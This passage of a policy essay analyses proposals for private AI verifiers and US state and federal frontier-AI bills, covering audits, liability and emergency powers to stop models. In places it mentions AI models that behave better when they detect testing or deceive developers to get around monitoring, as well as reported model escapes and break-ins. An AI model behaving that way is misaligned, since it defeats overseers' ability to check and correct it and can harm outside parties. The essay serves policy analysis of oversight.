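The market is meant to attract money and engineers to regulation. Hadfield and Clark cite a Georgetown University estimate that only 2% of AI research concerned safety in 2024. A company that invented a cheaper way to find dangerous faults could win clients from its rivals and profit, whereas a civil servant with the same idea would have to ask for funding.

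Private regulators in this design compete on cost and efficiency rather than safety, because they all have to reach the outcome that government has set and a developer has no reason to pay for more. The market should therefore produce cheaper ways to reach the required level of safety, but that level will rise only when officials raise it. Officials would need enough expertise to know when to raise it, and Hadfield and Clark accept that their plan reduces the government's need for technical staff but does not remove it.

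They also expect officials to find it easier to watch five or ten private regulators than a thousand companies. That would be an advantage for hiring software or driverless cars, but it largely disappears for frontier AI, which has so few developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers could not support competing regulators.

Similar systems already exist for medical devices and legal services. Since 2017, a maker of medical devices has been able to hire one approved auditor and use its report in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, according to Clark and Hadfield. This growth shows that companies like to avoid repeated audits, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to tell whether the scheme had made devices safer. In England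 and Wales, a public board created under a 2007 law approves the bodies that regulate lawyers. There were nine such bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote.

### Ball's offer of protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark but would let developers choose whether to take part. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.

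If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The hospital could still sue the developer if the model escaped from a test and attacked the hospital on its own. Civil-rights and consumer-protection laws would still apply.

Ball defends this by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because a technology with so many uses can be misused in too many ways for its supplier to be held liable. He also imagines a world of apes in which one ape finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything drinkers did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water. Ball also worries that judges and juries without technical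 knowledge would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

The comparison works less well for a model that writes the attacker's software, because a phone company only carries a caller's words, while an AI developer can train its product to refuse. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. They cannot opt out of regulation as AI developers could under his plan.

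Developers might not find the offer attractive either. A developer would stay out if certification and the safety work it requires cost $20 million a year and it expected lawsuits over misuse to cost $5 million. Courts already excuse companies for much unforeseeable misuse, so the legal risk that Ball offers to remove may be small. His plan would attract more developers if the law first made them more liable. He also expects certificates to help developers win corporate customers. A hospital chain, for example, could insist on one.

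Ball anticipates that developers will look for the most lenient certifier. If a certifier ignores its clients' failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that careless companies like. But officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that served half the industry, because doing so would also expose its careful clients to lawsuits.

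Under Ball's seven-step outline, a hospital that could no longer sue would get nothing from the developer. He points out that an estimated 85% of the money in the federal vaccine injury programme reaches victims, a much larger share than in lawsuits, but his outline has no such fund. He is willing to consider weaker protection for developers. For example, they might be immune only for incidents that did less than $500 million of property damage, or a court might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

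### California, Virginia and Connecticut

California's SB 813 began as a version of that last idea. Under an early draft, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators later removed the presumption and replaced the attorney general, first with a new commission and then with an existing state agency, according to successive summaries of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

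The bill became law in September 2026 without the liability protection. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. By January 2028 the agency must take steps to select and regulate independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that will assess AI models. It must also set up working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. On the day the bill became law, Governor Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

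California does not require developers to use an IVO, and SB 813 as enacted does not guarantee them any advantage in court if they do, so demand will have to come from elsewhere. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) suggests that business customers, insurers or investors might insist on audits. Until they do, approved verifiers in California may have very little work.

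Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea. Connecticut has gone furthest, according to the Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. It enacted its scheme on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). That predates SB 813, which the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the first law of its kind in the nation.

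Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot programme that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant must name the risks it will check for, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. An approved IVO must report to the department every year and have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use.

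This is an important departure from Hadfield and Clark's design, in which government sets the outcomes because deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice. In Connecticut, the verifier proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the department decides whether to approve the verifier. Officials can reject a bad proposal, but they start from a level chosen by a private applicant.

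If a hospital sued the developer of a certified model over computers the model had damaged, the developer could present the certificate as evidence, provided it covered that kind of harm. The judge or jury would decide how much weight to give it. If the attorney general or a state agency brought the case, the certificate would be inadmissible and could not support any defence. The table compares the effect of each scheme on a hospital that sues after a criminal misuses a certified model.

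| Scheme | Effect of certification on the hospital's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Ball's main proposal | The developer is immune unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| Early draft of SB 813 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the hospital can try to prove otherwise |
| Connecticut's pilot | The developer can present its certificate, and the court decides what it is worth |
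| SB 813 as enacted | The law gives the certificate no special effect |

In Connecticut, a single subsection admits certificates in private lawsuits and bars them from the state's enforcement cases. The whole subsection does not apply to a developer that acted recklessly, misled its verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. Read literally, this exception would lift the ban on using a certificate against the attorney general for those developers. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and they have time to correct it before the pilot starts.

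The department can withdraw approval from an IVO that is not independent or whose checks are ineffective. It can also do so if a certified model causes the harm the IVO was supposed to guard against and the failure reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The department must run the pilot within its existing funds and evaluate it by the end of 2028, at most 18 months after it starts. The IVOs may have certified only a few models by then, so officials could learn whether developers want to take part but would be unlikely to learn whether certification prevents rare disasters.

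Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents developments like these as a sign that the most influential people in American AI policy are converging on the idea. Much of the support comes from Fathom itself, which backed SB 813 and turned the proposal Ball wrote while he was one of its fellows into model legislation. But the idea also has supporters outside this circle. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he called for a market in AI testing companies.

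### Why a verifier might be lenient

Under most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. LawAI considers this the main flaw and compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies, which had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. When John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909, investors paid for the ratings, so an agency that misled them would lose business. Clark and Hadfield explain that two changes undid this incentive. In the 1930s, financial regulators began to rely on ratings, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds that the agencies considered speculative. In the 1970s, the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds. A company now needed a good rating to reach many investors, and could choose which agency to pay for one.

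Credit rating agencies gave the energy company Enron a high rating until it went bankrupt in 2001. In the 2008 crisis, whole classes of mortgage investments suddenly fell from the highest rating to junk. Damage to their reputations did not make the agencies stricter. After errors forced Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

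Officials had also given up most of their means of control. The US Securities and Exchange Commission protected approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law forbade it to regulate the agencies' methods. Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators need strong public supervision, or they may compete by lowering their standards. They add that financial rules came to depend so heavily on ratings that a threat to remove an agency's approval was hard to believe. Ball's commission could face the same difficulty if it threatened to remove a popular certifier's license.

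The number of clients matters as well. Suppose a verifier has n clients and each brings in the same profit. It discovers that one client's model is unsafe. If it refuses a certificate, that client leaves and the verifier keeps n − 1 clients. If it approves the model, it keeps all n clients unless officials find out, in which case it loses its licence and all of them. Let p be the chance that officials find out. Honesty pays only if

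n − 1 > (1 − p)n, which simplifies to p > 1/n

A verifier with 20 clients will be honest if officials catch more than 5% of bad approvals, but one with two clients will be honest only if they catch more than half. If five verifiers shared ten frontier developers equally, each would have two. Having fewer verifiers would make each one less dependent on any single client, but it would also weaken competition and make officials more reluctant to close one. This is a serious problem for IVOs in frontier AI, and it would remain even if all their staff were honest people, because the lenient firms would end up with the clients.

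The aircraft industry, which Hadfield and Freedman cite as a model in Fortune (2026), also shows what happens when supervisors have too much to check. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its checking to staff managed by Boeing. A 2015 government report found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers and had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Clark and Hadfield think an independent verifier would have done better than Boeing's own employees. They are probably right, but an inspector who can check only nine people out of nearly 400 would not catch many lenient verifiers either.

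### Ways to keep verifiers honest

The most direct remedy is for government to assign the verifiers, perhaps by lottery. A verifier that failed an unsafe model would then lose no business, and the calculation above would no longer apply. But developers could not leave a verifier that was slow or expensive, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that pressure to improve regulation. Officials could keep some of it by giving more work to verifiers that found faults others had missed. They would also need to make each assignment last several years, because a verifier that has learned how a developer's systems work is much more useful than a newcomer.

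If developers still choose their verifiers, larger penalties can make up for a low chance of being caught. Suppose the verifier with two clients earns $10 million in profit from each, and officials detect only 10% of bad approvals. Its expected profit is $18 million if it approves the unsafe model and $10 million if it refuses. A fine of more than $80 million, on top of losing its licence, would make refusing more profitable. A small verifier couldn't pay such a fine, so legislators would have to make it put up the money in advance or buy insurance. LawAI prefers to require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it trusted a careless developer.

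Rules on independence can also help with conflicts of interest, since much of the necessary expertise is inside AI companies and people who leave them may still own shares. Ball suggests making verifiers' employees sell such shares, keeping recent industry staff off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of employees who come from the industry. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a proposal to accredit verifiers much as the EU accredits the private bodies that certify medical devices and other products. It would also give each AI developer something like an audit committee, the group of directors that deals with a company's accountants. This committee could choose the verifier instead of executives who are impatient to release a model. Under all of these rules, the verifier would still depend on the developer for business.

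Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and so risk depending financially on the companies they assess. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund, which would hire the verifiers but would then have to decide what to reward.

Paying verifiers for each fault they find works badly once developers improve. Suppose thorough testing costs $200,000 per model, and a verifier earns $1 million whenever it finds a dangerous fault. If 40% of models have one, testing earns $400,000 per model on average, twice what it costs. If developers become more careful and only 10% of models have a fault, testing earns $100,000 on average, so the verifier cuts back. Developers notice and take less care. The reward cannot keep the share of faulty models below 20%, because below that level testing costs more than it earns.

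It would be better to pay a fixed fee for every model and penalise the verifier if officials later find a fault that it should have caught. The verifier would then have a reason to keep looking even when most models are safe. If 10% of models have faults and officials discover half of those that a careless verifier misses, the total penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make the $200,000 test worth running. Officials would also need to excuse faults that no competent tester could have found, or verifiers would protect themselves by approving almost nothing.

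All these remedies except assignment depend on officials finding some of what the verifiers miss. A government that could not judge a frontier model at all could not run a licensing system for either the models or their verifiers. But licensing verifiers would require far fewer government experts than licensing models directly, because officials would need to retest only a sample of the models.

### What an audit can establish

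Even an honest verifier can certify only what it has been able to examine. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded Averi, a non-profit institute, to promote independent audits and help set standards for them. It does not carry out audits itself. Fortune reports that its funders include Fathom and an AI insurance company, and that it has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers.

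*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a proposed scale of assurance levels for these audits, from limited to very high. At each higher level, auditors get more access to the developer and assess more of what it does. The scale is meant to address a common weakness of certificates, which can show the same "passed" result after a week of testing as after a year of investigation.

A developer might claim that its model will not help anyone break into a hospital. An auditor who can only send prompts to the finished model for a few weeks can usefully report that certain attacks failed, but cannot tell whether the developer has changed the model since, or whether the model behaved better because it detected that it was being tested.

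An auditor with access to internal test results, monitoring records and staff could judge whether the safeguards work as the developer claims and whether the company follows its own procedures. Such access can change an auditor's assessment, as when METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples the company had kept out of its public report. But the auditor would still rely on the developer to hand over the right records. Anthropic's own first search for incidents missed a break-in by one of its models, so even a cooperative company may not know what its records contain.

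To rule out deliberate concealment, auditors would need continuing access and some way to check the records against evidence the developer did not select. They could then judge how the company behaves between inspections. Such access would be expensive, and it would create a new security risk, because someone could steal a model or its security plans from the auditor.

A court needs to know what kind of audit is behind a developer's certificate. Connecticut leaves minimum auditing standards to separate agreements between the department and each independent verification organization (IVO). Two developers could therefore show a jury similar certificates even if one developer's verifier had spent months inside the company and the other's had done little more than question the developer's chatbot.

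## United States bills that combine disclosure, audits and powers to intervene

Several bills in Congress would require outside checks of the largest frontier developers and let the federal government block a dangerous model. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. In Connecticut, by contrast, developers can choose whether to use a verifier, and a verifier cannot keep a model off the market.

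### From a voluntary order to a bill

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made early government access to certain models voluntary, but the administration has since become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. But this approach depends on the president, and a successor could drop it.

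Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it included rules for frontier models and covered other subjects from workforce training to international standards. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if it was "written by both parties".

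The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the frontier chapter and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of Averi, the institute that promotes AI audits, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing rules but wanted improvements.

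The preemption in the July bill is narrower in subject than the one in the June draft, but it would last until Congress repealed it instead of expiring after three years.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in California, New York and Illinois. Heavier duties apply in tiers, and a developer enters a tier only if its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years both exceed the tier's thresholds.

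| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, register, and pass a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

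Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, says that tying the duties to spending spares startups from red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The spending test also covers some well-funded companies that the states miss, because the states' main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI and had nothing to sell yet would escape both sets of main duties, however dangerous its model was.

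The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If engineers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a twentieth of the computing power, new models could fall below 10²⁶ calculations, and only Congress could bring them under the law. The ban on lowering thresholds is odd, since the bill directs the Under Secretary to take improvements in efficiency into account.

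### What developers would have to reveal

A large developer's safety framework would resemble the plans that the three states require. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The developer would still choose its own danger thresholds unless the Under Secretary required otherwise.

The bill's rules on reporting incidents are broader than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The escape of OpenAI's models to hack Hugging Face would probably count, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their monitoring, if the deception materially increased the catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Every three months, large developers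 would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Filing a report 100 days late could therefore cost up to $100 million. Only the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could sue for the money. The bill does not protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management who know that a report is missing.

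An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, so a vague framework could pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

The IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have seven days to say so. These are much better terms than METR has had as a voluntary reviewer. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

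The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Someone who suffered a serious injury, or the family of someone who died, could sue only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A hospital whose computers were ruined could not sue the IVO at all. Immunity may persuade more companies to become verifiers, but it removes one reason for them to be thorough. The threat of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to do careful work.

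### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The IVO has to decide whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, a model passes if

B > P × L

where B is the expected benefit, P is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

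Suppose a model might help someone start an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the loss is $1 trillion. If the model's expected benefits are $20 billion, the model passes if the chance of the epidemic is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion. An IVO would struggle to tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened. The bill also doesn't set a value for a life, so two honest IVOs could choose different values and reach opposite conclusions.

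The benefits are just as hard to define, because the bill does not specify whether IVOs should count a model's total benefit or only what it adds to existing models. If people could already get $15 billion of the $20 billion from an older and safer model, the new one would add only $5 billion and would fail even at a 1% risk. The bill's definition also counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic harms, so harm spread over many smaller attacks would not count against a model.

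The more useful a model is, the more danger the test allows. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits could pass with almost a 20% chance of causing the epidemic. The test also doesn't require every worthwhile precaution. A $100 million safeguard that cut the $20 billion model's risk from 1% to 0.5% would save $5 billion in expected losses. A court using the Learned Hand test would find the developer negligent for leaving it out, but the model would pass the federal test without it.

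In the bill's favour, any regulator that approves some models and rejects others has to weigh benefits somehow, because no frontier model is free of risk. The Under Secretary, who must find an IVO's methods adequate before licensing it, could also make the test stricter in practice by refusing applicants that relied on optimistic guesses or ignored cheap safeguards. Congress would do better to write the stricter test into the law, for example by requiring developers to take any precaution that costs much less than the harm it would prevent.

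If a model failed, the IVO would recommend corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that response was enough. The model would not automatically leave the market. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file these documents, but it does not expressly forbid a developer to release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might include such a release, though the phrase could also refer to corrections by the IVO.

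### How the government could stop a model

The secretary of commerce could order the suspension or restriction of a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the secretary.

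The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to hold one, decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

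A developer could challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. While only a provisional order was in force, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully.

A mistaken provisional order could cost a developer with $2 billion of yearly revenue about $250 million if it stopped all sales for 45 days, though an order against one new model would usually cost much less. Because the secretary is a political appointee, the Cato Institute's fear that politicians would punish companies they dislike also applies here. The written reasons, time limits and reports to Congress would offer some protection. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any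 federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The secretary's power to stop a model depends largely on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be near, not the harm itself, so the secretary could stop a model because its release next week would create a serious risk of disaster next year. A court might instead expect evidence that people were about to be hurt. Officials could then do nothing about a model that failed the IVO's test but threatened no immediate disaster.

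### State laws and Trahan's revision

The July bill would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. But they could not require incident reports sooner than the federal deadline of 72 hours, or broader audits than federal law requires, even if the federal rules proved too weak.

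Trahan said in July that a "single, clear national standard" would protect the public without slowing innovation. A coalition of safety and consumer groups disagreed in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by government, not AI companies.

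Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November that leaves stronger state laws in place. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still has no binding federal safety standards and remains the least prescriptive of the three main bills now in Congress. Obernolte, who led the original, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Developers would have less reason to support it, because it would add a federal regulator without removing the state ones.

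Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had defended the July bill as an imperfect first step that could pass. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, he asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

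### Government testers and limits on speed

On the same day as Trahan's revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors promised civil penalties, emergency powers and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will back a bill without preemption.

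They released a fuller discussion draft in early December, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A standard could be more specific than FRONTIER's comparison of benefits and risks. For example, it might forbid releasing a model that took over a simulated hospital network in more than a certain share of attempts. However, officials would have to keep such tests up to date, and a model might behave better because it detected that it was being tested.

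The draft would also let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would apply to every American developer at once, which addresses the problem that a company loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone. They would not cover foreign developers that do no business in the United States.

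Their main objection is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency powers would be available almost immediately. The original FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write rules for IVOs, and very large developers would have a year to hire one after the first suitable IVO got its licence. Even if that IVO were licensed on the day the rules were ready, compulsory assessment might not begin for 18 months. At the current pace, developers would release several new models in that time. Beyer says Congress must act swiftly but also "get it right", and he and his co-sponsors are still asking experts for advice.

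Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week as the SAFE draft. It would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the assessments. This is full licensing, but it is much less restrictive than Sanders and Casar's proposal to ban superintelligence.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September a group of senators from both parties was negotiating a different bill and might introduce it within days, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). It would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The secretary of commerce could ask a developer to prove it was taking such steps, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters,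 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the government could block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws.

A duty of care can apply to a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. If a new model learned to disable hospital alarms, the secretary would not need to issue a rule on alarms before asking what the developer had done about it. The weakness is that "reasonable" may come to mean whatever most developers already do. For this reason, the groups that wrote to Senate leaders wanted government to set the standards.

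The senators had not published the bill's text when these reports appeared, and the bill was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. It is therefore unclear which developers it would cover, what evidence would justify blocking a model and which state laws would survive. The biggest unknown is whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty, which would make it work much like liability for negligence. If only the secretary could enforce the duty, it would not help a hospital in court.

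In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan to address catastrophic risks from AI.

The table compares the three proposals that lawmakers from both parties have worked on.

| Proposal | Disclosure | Standards | Audits | Liability | Power to stop | State laws |
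|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Minimum contents for frameworks, and a comparison of benefits and risks | Yearly audit, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers | No new rule for developers, and near-immunity for IVOs | Emergency orders | Overrides state rules in three areas (Trahan's revision leaves stronger laws in place) |
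| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Set by government | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders | Blocks on release and emergency orders | Stronger laws remain |
| Senate duty of care | Proof of reasonable steps, if the secretary asks | Reasonable care, with details unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Blocks on unsafe models, with conditions unpublished | Overridden, with the extent unpublished |

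### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let evaluators work without a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it could leave Congress less willing to pass something stronger. He thinks Anthropic's business interests are outweighing its safety concerns.

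After criticism of the draft's override of state laws, Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but this does not answer the objection about blocking models. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could stay in use until the government won in court, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Requiring the government to go to court first could protect developers from a politically motivated order, which is a reasonable concern. Congress could get most of the benefit of both approaches by letting the secretary stop a model at once and requiring a judge to review the order within days.

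### One dangerous model under each proposal

A hypothetical developer has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI in the past three years, which puts it in FRONTIER's top tier. Its own testers find that a new model can take over hospital networks with little human help, and that one attack could seriously injure more than 50 patients. The developer believes its safeguards will prevent this and plans to release the model in four weeks. In this example, every duty in each proposal is already in force.

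Under the original FRONTIER Act, officials might not learn of a worrying test result before the model is released. Such a result is a reportable incident only if the developer loses control of the model or another listed event occurs. The IVO could see the result and would have to warn the secretary within 72 hours if it considered the risk imminent. Otherwise, its next regular report might be months away. The developer would have to publish its risk assessment, with some redactions, but only by the day of release. Requiring the developer to tell the Under Secretary within days when a test crosses one of its own danger thresholds would close this gap with little added burden.

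Government evaluators would learn of the danger sooner under the SAFE AI Act because they would test the model themselves. Under the Senate proposal, the secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps, but would first need to know enough about the danger to make that demand.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the release | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Only the developer | The order gives officials no licensing power |
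| FRONTIER Act (July) | The secretary of commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding |
| SAFE AI Act | The secretary of commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator | The developer fails to obtain approval |
| Senate duty of care | The federal government | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

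These differences matter most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail against a skilled attacker. A regulator under the MONITOR Act could withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need to convince a judge, and a 70% chance that the safeguards would hold might be enough for the developer to win. The secretary's position under the FRONTIER Act lies between these two, since a preliminary determination could allow up to 45 days for more tests.

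If the developer released the model and a criminal used it to attack a hospital, the FRONTIER Act would not change who pays for the damage. The hospital would still have to prove negligence under state law, though the developer's published risk assessment and the IVO's reports might help. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions by the models themselves, so it would help the hospital more if the model had escaped and attacked on its own. In either case, the damages could exceed what the developer could pay, and the FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to carry insurance.
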